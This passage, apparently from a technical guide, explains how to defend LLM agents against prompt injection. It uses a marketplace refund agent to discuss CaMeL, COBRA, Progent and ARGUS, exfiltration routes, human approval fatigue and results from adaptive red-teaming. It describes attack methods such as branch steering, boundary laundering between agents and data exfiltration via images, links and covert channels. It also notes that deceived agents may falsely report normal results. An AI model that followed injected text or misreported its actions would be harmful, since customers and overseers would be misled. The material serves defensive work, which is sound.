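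An attacker can't add a branch to the agent's plan but can influence which one the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The reading model identified it as a real one, so the agent followed its plan and clicked it, which opened the attacker's site. They also had other models check the reading model's output, but altered pixels in an advertisement got past even the strictest version of this check.

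*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports 74 tests of such attacks. They succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% of the time against the version of CaMeL for computer use, so separating the two models made almost no difference.

The separation did poorly, but this wasn't a fair test of CaMeL as a whole because Foerster and colleagues had left out its policies. They did so because a click has no fixed meaning, and the same click could open a preview or confirm a payment. Policies suit the refund agent better because its refund tool takes a named amount, which a policy can check.

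Zingrillo and colleagues' own system, COBRA, restores some of that protection for computer use. Before reading any untrusted data, its planning model writes down which sites, tools and values each branch may use. Software then checks the requests that leave the computer, whatever the agent clicked on. None of 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, but 174 did when the researchers switched off the protection each attack was meant to test. COBRA blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 runs without an attack.

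Neither COBRA nor CaMeL verifies whether the condition that selected a branch was true. A buyer who falsely claims a lamp is broken makes the refund program take the "damaged" branch and gets $40 back, though the policy on amounts prevents a $500 refund.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contains. Write *S*(*d*) for the set of call sequences that complete the task when the data is *d*. The task is data independent if at least one sequence is in *S*(*d*) for every possible *d*:

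⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅.

Sending a summary of today's messages to a manager meets this condition, because the agent makes the same calls whatever the messages contain. Working through a to-do list doesn't, because the agent has to read the list to find out what to do.

On AgentDojo, about 43% of the banking and workplace chat tasks depended on data in this way, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. In many banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as a request to make a payment. FIDES blocks most of these tasks, correctly under its policy, because the labels don't distinguish the user's own instructions in the file from an attacker's.

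A planner can sometimes work around this by listing the possible outcomes in advance, as the refund program does. This works if the list is complete or staff can handle whatever falls under "other".

Foerster and colleagues found that plans for computer use averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo. About half of the steps in the computer-use plans were fallbacks that never ran. Of 109 tasks that an ordinary agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the isolated version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five.

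The agent can also fill a gap in the plan by asking the user, though this depends on what the user can supply. In 11 of COBRA's test tasks, the request left out a value the agent needed, such as a delivery address. COBRA completed 10 of these when a simulated user typed in the missing value. When the user instead told it to use the record on file, it completed none and stopped safely each time. A support worker would probably find that frustrating, since much of the agent's job is to look things up.

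### Labels lost between agents

Isolation depends on correct trust labels. The data injection tests described earlier exposed a bug that dropped CaMeL's trust label when a model extracted a value. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) discusses another gap, which other researchers found in how CaMeL's interpreter handles conditions.

Suppose a program sets the refund to the full price, then halves it if the buyer's message says the lamp still works. If the message doesn't say so, the interpreter skips the second line. The amount keeps its trusted label, even though the buyer's message determined it. A sound interpreter would also have to track the skipped line.

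Peters-Gill and colleagues mainly study what happens when several agents work together. In many systems, a coordinating agent now gives jobs to specialised agents, each of which treats the coordinator as its user. The researchers built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction.

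The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to the next.

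They also prove that in any system with at least two agents arranged this way and a source of untrusted data, protecting each agent separately can't guarantee that the data won't change the system's actions. The proof assumes that agents can pass tool results to each other, which is usually why developers connect them.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of variables, which that model can use only by name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels when passed between agents. In the marketplace, the refund agent could tell an email agent to send the buyer "the attached explanation", but couldn't paste the buyer's complaint into that instruction.

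The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work between several agents, with 949 attacks for each model and defence:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL on the separate agents used boundary laundering. The rates are low, and for the newer models there was little or nothing left to prevent. These results don't show that the newer models are safe without isolation. The researchers point out that in a large public competition, people who adapted their attacks had some success against every frontier model included. The main reason to isolate a strong model is to have a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attacker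 words the text.

### What isolation costs

Isolation still makes agents less capable, but the loss seems to be smaller with better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested agents on 112 tasks about maintaining industrial equipment, with no attacks. Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

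Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. In some cases, one agent couldn't find data for the dates in the request and returned data for nearby dates instead. The coordinator's program was already fixed, so it continued without accounting for the different dates. A refund program would need an explicit check that the record it received was for order 1182.

The results also vary a lot between benchmarks. In the tests of task tampering described earlier, CaMeL completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks. All these figures come from benchmarks, so they don't measure how well an isolated agent would serve real customers.

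Running costs depend on the design. On computer-use tasks, Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while FIDES used 29.6 times as many. CaMeL plans once, whereas their version of FIDES resent the full history to the planning model at every step. Using more tokens usually makes an agent slower and more expensive. The difference should be much smaller for the refund agent, which makes only a few calls per case.

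The reading model can be smaller and cheaper than the planning model, which offsets some of this cost. Willison notes that it could run on the user's computer, so that the company providing the planning model never receives the private data.

Writing the policies may be the biggest obstacle. Somebody has to decide which values each tool may accept from which sources, and keep those decisions up to date. Willison is "deeply nervous" about leaving this to end users. Developers also have extra work, because a model that writes its program before receiving any data needs an exact description of what each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add one to every tool in their tests.

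Models can draft the policies, but not yet reliably enough to skip review. Zingrillo and colleagues compared COBRA's automatically generated rules with rules they had written by hand for 30 cases. The generated rules were right in 28 cases, blocked a legitimate operation in one, and permitted an unauthorised operation in another.

A general assistant with hundreds of tools would need many such rules, and its users would keep asking for things nobody had anticipated. The refund agent has only two tools that can do much harm, refunds and email, and the inventory already lists which fields may supply their values. One person could write its policy and another could check it.

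## Validating actions and limiting what a deceived agent can do

A hostile message that deceives the refund agent need not do the marketplace much harm. The agent can leak only data it can access, and every refund it proposes still passes through ordinary software, which can block the refund without detecting the attack.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent can leak private data to an attacker if it can access the data, read text the attacker can write, and send data out. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. EchoLeak was one example. Another was a GitHub connector that supplied all three by itself, because it could read public posts, read private code and publish proposed changes.

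Removing any one element changes the worst that can happen. For the refund agent, the options would be:

| Element removed | How the marketplace could do it | Worst data leak left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | The agent emails many customers' addresses to a stranger |
| Private data | Let the agent open only the order in dispute | A stranger learns the details of one order |
| Untrusted content | Let the agent read only prices and policy pages | None that an outsider's text can cause, but the agent can't read complaints |
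| A way to send data out | Let the agent write only drafts, on a screen that loads nothing from other sites | Private data reaches a support worker who didn't need it |

Willison lists more than a dozen products that had the flaw between 2023 and 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out, which Willison considers generally the easiest of the three elements to remove. But vendors can't protect customers who combine the elements themselves, for instance by connecting a tool that adds the third element to an agent that already has the other two.

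Preventing data leaks is harder for the refund agent because the attacker may be the buyer. A rule that the agent may email only the address on file would stop a stranger from receiving data, but a hostile buyer could still receive the fraud team's note about them. The confidentiality labels described earlier would block that email, but it is simpler not to give the agent access to the note.

### Meta's Rule of Two

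The trifecta covers only data theft, and a buyer who wants an undeserved refund doesn't need to steal any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers a wider range of harm. It says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally.

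"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record or a bank balance. An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, which can be a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta's example is an email assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its user with spam. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change its permissions during a session. For example, it might research something on the web and then gain access to internal systems, as long as it permanently loses the ability to communicate externally.

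Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers access to any system that matters, as well as private data, so an agent without it can change things only somewhere harmless, such as a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

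The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule less useful as a quick test because the developer first has to decide which systems matter. The payment system clearly matters, so the refund agent has all three properties even if it never reads anything confidential. Trusting certain senders is also less safe than it looks, since an attacker can steal a friend's account or get the friend to forward something.

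Meta says that the rule doesn't cover less serious outcomes, such as misinformation in the agent's answer, and that a design can satisfy it and still fail if users confirm warnings blindly. The rule also doesn't fit some useful products well. For example, stopping to ask a person defeats the purpose of an agent that works in the background.

### Checking a refund against the order record

Since the refund agent needs all three properties, the marketplace has to validate its actions. Refunds suit this well because the marketplace already holds a trusted record of what each buyer paid and from which account. A check might look like this:

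```
def check_refund(call, case):
    order = orders.read(case.order_id)
    if call.order_id != case.order_id:
        return "block"
    if call.amount <= 0:
        return "block"
    if order.refunded + call.amount > order.price_paid:
        return "block"
    if call.recipient != order.paying_account:
        return "block"
    if call.amount > 200:
        return "ask a person"
    return "allow"
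```

Here `call` is the refund the agent proposes and `case` is the dispute the support worker opened. The code reads the order record directly, so a false total in the agent's context can't affect the comparison.

Suppose the buyer of the $40 lamp has already received $15 for a cracked shade, and the agent now proposes a full refund. The total would be $55, so the code blocks the refund. A check that compared only the new amount with the price would have allowed it. The application also has to lock the order while it checks and pays, or two $40 refunds sent at the same moment could both pass the check.

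Removing an input from the tool is even safer than checking it. If the refund tool accepts only an order number and an amount, the payment software can return the money to the account that paid, so an attacker has no recipient to change.

The comparison gives no protection if a buyer can change the account on file by sending a message, so the marketplace should require a separate login and perhaps a waiting period for that change.

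### Where no record exists

An email body is much harder to validate. Suppose a false claim in the buyer's message leads the agent to write: "Please keep the lamp. We will also pay for a replacement from any shop." Here is what ordinary code can do with each part of that email:

| Part of the email | Check |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Compare with the buyer's address on file |
| Links and attachments | Remove them |
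| Order number and refund amount | Fill them in from the payment record |
| Promise of a replacement | None, because no record lists everything an email may promise |

A search for words such as "replacement" would miss the same promise worded differently and would block honest emails about replacement lamps. A second language model could compare the email with the policy, but it could make a mistake or be misled by the same claim.

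Microsoft points out that an assistant deceived by a malicious email can send phishing links to its user's colleagues, and that these messages pass the usual checks for forged email because they come from the user's account.

The marketplace can avoid most of this with a fixed template, in which the agent picks the outcome from a list and software fills in the rest. When a case needs a personal explanation, the agent can send a draft to a support worker. Buyers would get stiffer emails, but that seems acceptable.

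### Tool policies

Writing a separate check for every tool soon becomes tedious, so researchers have built general systems for such rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe one that compares each tool call with a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. Simplified, a policy for the lamp dispute might be:

```
allow get_order      if order == 1182
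allow get_messages   if order == 1182
allow refund         if order == 1182 and amount <= 40
allow send_email     if recipient is the buyer or seller on file
```

Progent can write its own policy. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the team's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs in an email from Alice:

1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
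2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for that.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the rule so that the agent can message only that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

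The planted instruction might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to a solver, a program that can determine whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a change from *P* to *P*′ automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Anything else needs approval, so hostile text can't silently give the agent new permissions. It might still get the model to narrow a rule to the wrong person and stop the task.

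With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent lost little or no utility on either. Those tests simulated a careless user who approved every request for more permissions. When a careful person reviewed the policies instead, the rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of the policy changes needed approval, so the reviewer had little to do.

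These results are narrower than the figures make them look. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that try to make the agent choose a different, legitimate hotel, because an attacker who controls the information could change it and would fool a person too. That exclusion is fair for a system that controls permissions, but it leaves out task tampering. Progent made little difference when Zhang and colleagues tested it on tampered disputes and similar tasks.

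*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent does not cover attacks on the agent's text output, that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile tool results could loosen a policy during an update. The solver largely addresses the last problem, provided that whoever approves the changes reviews them carefully. When Shi and colleagues tested attacks aimed at the updates, with every request approved automatically, success rates rose only slightly.

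Open-ended tasks are a bigger practical problem. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed 53% of ordinary tasks without a defence, 7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. They were comparing these defences with their own system, AuthGraph, so another team might get better results with Progent and CaMeL. The refund agent's tasks are more predictable, so a short handwritten policy is workable.

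### Permissions for one case at a time

A policy outside the agent can contain mistakes, so the agent's own credentials should be narrow too. Microsoft advises giving agents short-lived privileges that are removed after each use. When a support worker opens the lamp dispute, the application could issue a credential that works only for order 1182 and expires when the case closes.

If the marketplace has 10,000 open orders averaging $40, an agent could pay out $400,000 with a general refund credential, but at most $40 with the narrow one. A daily limit on total refunds would limit the loss if the software that issues credentials also failed.

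Microsoft also recommends checking sequences of tool calls, because two calls that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. The agent might reasonably read a note from the fraud team in one case and email a buyer in another. Software could withdraw the email tool once the agent has read such a note.

### Blocking the ways out

Closing every route for stolen data is harder than removing the email tool. Microsoft describes four kinds of route:

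| Route | How data gets out | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The browser requests an image from an address containing the data | Load no images from other sites |
| Links | The user clicks on such an address | Show only links that the application itself supplies |
| Tools | The agent posts the data somewhere public | Restrict the destinations |
| Covert channels | The attacker observes whether the agent used a tool | Hard to close completely |

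A covert channel can be very slow. An attacker who learns one yes-or-no answer per task would need 54 tasks to get an arbitrary 16-digit number. Closing the other routes is therefore worthwhile even if this one stays open.

Microsoft blocked image requests after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that used them, and took similar steps against certain links. Lists of approved destinations need maintenance because approved domains can lapse, as one did in ForcedLeak. Meta also suggests letting the travel assistant in its example open only addresses that a trusted source returned, never one that the assistant put together itself. That rule would have stopped the attack on Rovo, which depended on an address that the agent had filled with private data.

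Output filtering checks a model's text before it is sent. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a model's instructions and had a second model, acting as a user, keep attacking it directly, revising its attempts after each round of ten. Every defence that relied on the model, including instructions never to reveal credentials, failed badly within 300 rounds. A filter that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, alone or combined with the other defences.

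This result is less conclusive than it seems, because the filter and the scoring checked for almost the same thing. The researchers counted a leak only if the reply contained a secret, the assistant's name, or at least seven consecutive words from the instructions. A reply that spelled a secret backwards could have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

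An exact filter is still useful for strings the marketplace knows in advance, such as access keys, and for recognisable formats such as card numbers. It can't detect the fraud team's suspicions once the agent has paraphrased them. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of the model's instructions where possible.

### Asking which evidence supports an action

A fixed rule works when the marketplace knows in advance where each value should come from, but many requests don't specify this. If a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, the agent has to take the amount and the account from the bill, which might also contain a planted request for an extra "service charge". A policy that allows payments would allow the planted charge as well as the real one.

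Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, try to separate the two by looking at the evidence for each action:

1. Before the agent reads anything, a model extracts the limits of the task from the user's request, such as "pay one bill".
2. As text arrives, ARGUS records which earlier step led the agent to it. A model divides the text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. A claim about company policy is anomalous unless something the agent has already read supports it.
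3. When the agent proposes an action that changes something, a model traces each value in it back to the passages it came from.
4. If any value rests on an anomalous passage, another check asks whether the benign passages alone would support it.
5. A last check compares the whole action with the limits from the first step. ARGUS then allows the action, or blocks it and tells the agent what to verify.

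ARGUS prevents anomalous passages from justifying an action but doesn't delete them, because many are harmless and deleting them made the agent less useful. In the lamp dispute, a buyer's claim that the policy allows a $60 refund could not justify the refund unless the policy page supported it.

The team built a benchmark of 40 such tasks with eight attacks on each. The results for GPT-4o-mini include two other defences. ToolFilter uses the user's request to decide which tools to permit, and MELON runs the agent again with the request masked to see which actions the outside text causes by itself.

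| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| ToolFilter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

ARGUS is the best compromise here, and it used only 24% more tokens than the undefended agent. The test had only 40 tasks, though, so the loss of utility amounts to two tasks. ARGUS also didn't help the agent finish its work under attack, which would matter to a business that still has to process the refund.

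When attackers had full details of ARGUS and rewrote their text to get past it, their success rate rose to 5.9%. They tested each final version only once, so a more persistent attacker might do better. Messages passed between agents were the weakest point, where the success rate rose from 2.5% to 15%. The labels and checks all depend on language models that read the hostile text, so ARGUS can't offer the guarantee that a comparison with the order record does. It was also less effective in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

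Before the agent reads any data, AuthGraph decides which tool may supply each value. As the agent works, a second model records where the agent's values seem to have come from. Hostile text can mislead that model, so Wang and colleagues check values against the tools' original output, not the model's summary. Removing this source check raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 1% to 18%.

If AuthGraph can't find the value word for word, the comparison depends on a language model's judgement. AuthGraph also took 1.87 times as long per task as an undefended agent and used 4.23 times as many tokens. On AgentDyn, it cut the attack success rate for GPT-4o from 39% to 2% and still completed 51% of ordinary tasks, so it handles open-ended work much better than Progent did in the same tests.

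Evidence can be consistent and still be false. Weng and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker forged an invoice that was the only evidence of where to send a payment, and ARGUS let the payment through. They conclude that systems like ARGUS also need signed records, checks on who issued a document, and comparisons between records. A company that keeps its suppliers' account numbers in its own database could have rejected that invoice with one line of code.

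### Asking a person

Meta and Microsoft both fall back on human approval when software can't determine whether to allow an action. Approval works only if the person gets accurate information and is attentive enough to use it.

A deceived agent will probably repeat the false information in its explanation, as the coding agents did in the data injection tests, and a well-written explanation can make a refund look safer than the bare figures would. For a refund, the approval screen should show these items, taken from the original records:

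- the order number, item and price paid
- the proposed refund and any earlier refunds
- the account that will receive the money
- the reason the software asked for approval
- the buyer's own words, labelled as the buyer's.

The agent's explanation can appear lower down, clearly marked. If a manager's approval matters, the screen should show the entry in the approval system, or state that there isn't one.

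It is harder to design a system that keeps users attentive to permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

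Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a classifier that evaluates each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that it had missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was using this study to justify replacing most approval requests with its own classifier, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But figures from real use suggest the same thing. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some of those rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but people seem to pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

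Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue. As an alternative, it describes a sandbox, which is safe but needs new configuration for each capability.

The refund desk should therefore ask for approval only rarely. If it handles 500 refunds a day and only the 4% above $200 need approval, staff review 20 instead of 500. Attackers who learn the threshold will stay below it, so it should also apply to each buyer's total over a period such as a month. Ordinary code can block any refund above the price paid without asking staff, because no explanation should justify one.

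### Deciding whether the remaining risk is tolerable

The National Cyber Security Centre and Microsoft both expect some injections to succeed and prefer safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement. Microsoft compares this approach to how software engineers handle memory bugs. They try to remove the bugs, but also add protections that make any remaining ones harder to exploit. OpenAI likewise tells businesses that authorisation controls must work even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

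They differ more in emphasis. Microsoft recommends many layers, including its own classifier, and calls a person's approval of risky actions the last line of defence. Anthropic's study suggests that such approval is often a weak defence. David C, writing for the Centre, doesn't include human approval in his list of measures. He warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection and against filters that block known phrases, since attackers can always reword the phrases.

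He puts more weight on monitoring. Attackers usually need several attempts, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack before it succeeds. In the marketplace, a blocked attempt to refund $500 on a $40 lamp is much better evidence of trouble than an alarm from a text classifier, because an honest case should rarely lead to such an attempt.

David C also goes further than Microsoft by accepting that some systems shouldn't use a language model at all. In its guidance, Microsoft lists the drawbacks of its defences but assumes that the organisation will build the system. The Centre's position is more sensible, because adding layers of defence doesn't help if the loss from one failure is unacceptable.

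The refund agent probably passes this test. With the checks in place, a buyer who deceives it gets back at most what they paid. If 2% of 500 daily cases ended in a wrongful $40 refund, the marketplace would lose $400 a day. It could compare that loss with the cost of having staff read every case.

The marketplace should not, however, let the agent change the bank account that receives a seller's earnings. Sellers should make that change themselves, through an ordinary form behind a strong login. A single wrong change could divert every later payment, and the code has no trusted record to check the new account against, because the request is meant to replace that record.

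## Testing the defences and repeating the vetting

The estimate that wrongful refunds might cost $400 a day was based on the assumption that 2% of cases go wrong. The marketplace can replace that assumption with evidence by attacking its own agent, and it has to repeat these attacks when its sources, tools or model change.

### What a test case contains

A test case combines an ordinary task, an attacker's role, a source that the attacker controls and a harmful outcome. The role limits what the tester may do. For example, a tester playing a seller can edit a listing but not the order record.

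| Ordinary task | Attacker's role | Controlled source | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle a dispute over a $40 lamp | Buyer | Email body | The agent proposes a refund that the policy doesn't allow |
| Settle the same dispute | Seller | Listing text | The agent refuses a refund that is due |
| Answer a question about a delivery | Stranger with no account | Email body | The agent emails out another customer's address |
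| Settle a dispute over a missing parcel | Someone with the courier's access key | Tracking status | The agent refuses a refund for a parcel that never arrived |
| Settle a later dispute | Buyer in an earlier case | Note on a past case | The agent applies a rule that isn't in the policy |

Testers should define the harmful outcome before they start, then check the payment records and sent mail to see whether it occurred. The agent's own answer is unreliable, because a deceived agent may report that everything went normally.

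The inventory also serves as a checklist for testing. Each field that an outsider can write needs at least one test for each form of attack: a planted command, an imitation of trusted data and a false statement about the dispute. The price field needs tests too, even though no outsider writes it, because a buyer might imitate it in the delivery note. Testing the notes on past cases requires planting text in one dispute and looking for its effect in a later one.

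Every hostile test case should have a matching legitimate one. If one tester falsely claims that a manager approved a refund, another should make the same claim when it is true. Otherwise, the marketplace could mistake an agent that distrusts everybody for a secure one.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes testing each attack on an email-reading agent with many different conversation histories, because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user had discussed before. The marketplace could similarly try each hostile message in disputes of different sizes and kinds.

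### Measuring attack success and utility together

An attack success rate means little without a measure of the agent's utility, because an agent that refused every refund would never pay a fraudulent one. Testers should measure utility both with and without an attack, because a failed attack can still stop the agent from finishing a case.

Suppose testers run 200 hostile cases and 200 ordinary ones. A stricter filter cuts successful attacks from 8 to 2, but it also cuts completed ordinary cases from 190 to 170. At 500 cases a day, staff would have to handle about 50 more themselves. Whether the filter is worth that extra work depends on how many of the 500 are hostile, which can't be determined from the test.

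Small tests also can't detect small losses of utility. If an agent completes 95 of 100 ordinary tasks, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Running the same cases before and after a change helps, because testers can then examine those whose results differ.

### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

Researchers at ETH Zurich developed AgentDojo, which made such tests easy to repeat. In each test, the agent works on a legitimate task for its user in one of four simulated settings and encounters text written to make it do something else. The original attacks are fixed, so everyone can run the same ones and compare results. Developers can also train models against them, and by mid-2025 the attacks no longer worked on new frontier models.

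The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had already shown that testing with fixed attacks can be misleading. In January 2025, its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described tests on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests an attacker doesn't need to know an application in detail.

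CAISI also found that attacks succeed more often when the attacker can repeat them. Across five harmful tasks, attacks worked 57% of the time on a single attempt but 80% of the time when the attacker could try 25 times. Models don't always respond in the same way, so an attack that fails once may work later.

Averages also hide differences in harm. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, but the 57% average gave them equal weight. The marketplace should report wrongful refunds separately from leaked addresses.

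*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on twelve defences, most of which had been published with attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting harmful content from a model. Each attack repeatedly tried some text, scored the system's response and revised the text. The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

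AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against Spotlighting, Microsoft's way of marking outside text, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks similarly raised the success rate against a defence that repeats the user's request after the outside text.

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a day's work on rented hardware can defeat it, even if few criminals would use that much computing power to get a refund. Their better evidence is perhaps that people can defeat defences too. In an online contest, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting.

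### The Gray Swan competition

Public competitions bring in more attackers than a company could employ. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one run by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios covering business tools, coding and computer use. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final answer.

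Participants made 8,648 successful attacks, including at least one against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%. The marketplace should give more weight to this share of scenarios than to the success rate per attempt, because an attacker who finds one message that works can send it again.

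The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had worked on the weaker Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks copied from a weak one will therefore make it look safer than it is. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so attackers may need to change a public attack very little to reuse it.

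Dziemian and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. They reason that participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, but participants divided their effort unevenly, and many were beginners. The requirement that attacks stay hidden also lowers the rates, although a wrongful refund costs the marketplace the same whether or not the agent mentions it.

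CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that comparisons like this can help businesses choose a model, because general capability was an unreliable guide to resistance. The results soon go out of date. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had repeated the competition several times by August 2026, and has since started a public bug bounty on production agents, which include the software around the model.

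### Where recent models stand

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that old attacks transferred from the Gray Swan competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then tested whether a stronger attacker could still succeed.

They built 100 scenarios from a collection of 249 simulated tools. In each one, the agent works on a user's request, such as booking a tutor, and the attacker controls part of the last tool result. The attacker wins if the agent's next step is to call a specific, unrelated tool with the right values. The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and their best attempts. Each attacking agent gets 20 attempts, or 320 in total per scenario.

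The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which every attack failed, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker:

| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker's ability made a large difference. Three older Gemini models, each given 150 attempts per scenario, never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the defended system stays the same, because attackers get access to better models.

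The 66% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 320 attempts succeeded, so it isn't the share of attacks that would work on a real product. After each attempt, the attacker also received a score showing how close it had come. Someone emailing the marketplace would get much less feedback, though a buyer would find out whether the refund arrived.

Kurakin and colleagues also deliberately gave the attackers harmless goals, such as recording a blood pressure reading, to measure whether a model follows instructions it should ignore, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous action. A model might resist more often if the goal were to steal passwords. But a wrongful $40 refund also looks like an ordinary action, so harmless goals are probably a fair test of the refund agent in this respect.

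Finally, the researchers switched off the Gemini models' outer defences, such as separate classifiers. In a smaller test, they left these on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. They used a weaker attacker and only 25 attempts, and succeeded in 6 of the scenarios. The outer defences therefore didn't stop every attack, but the two tests differ in too many ways to show how much the defences helped.

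Developers' own figures from 2026 are mostly lower:

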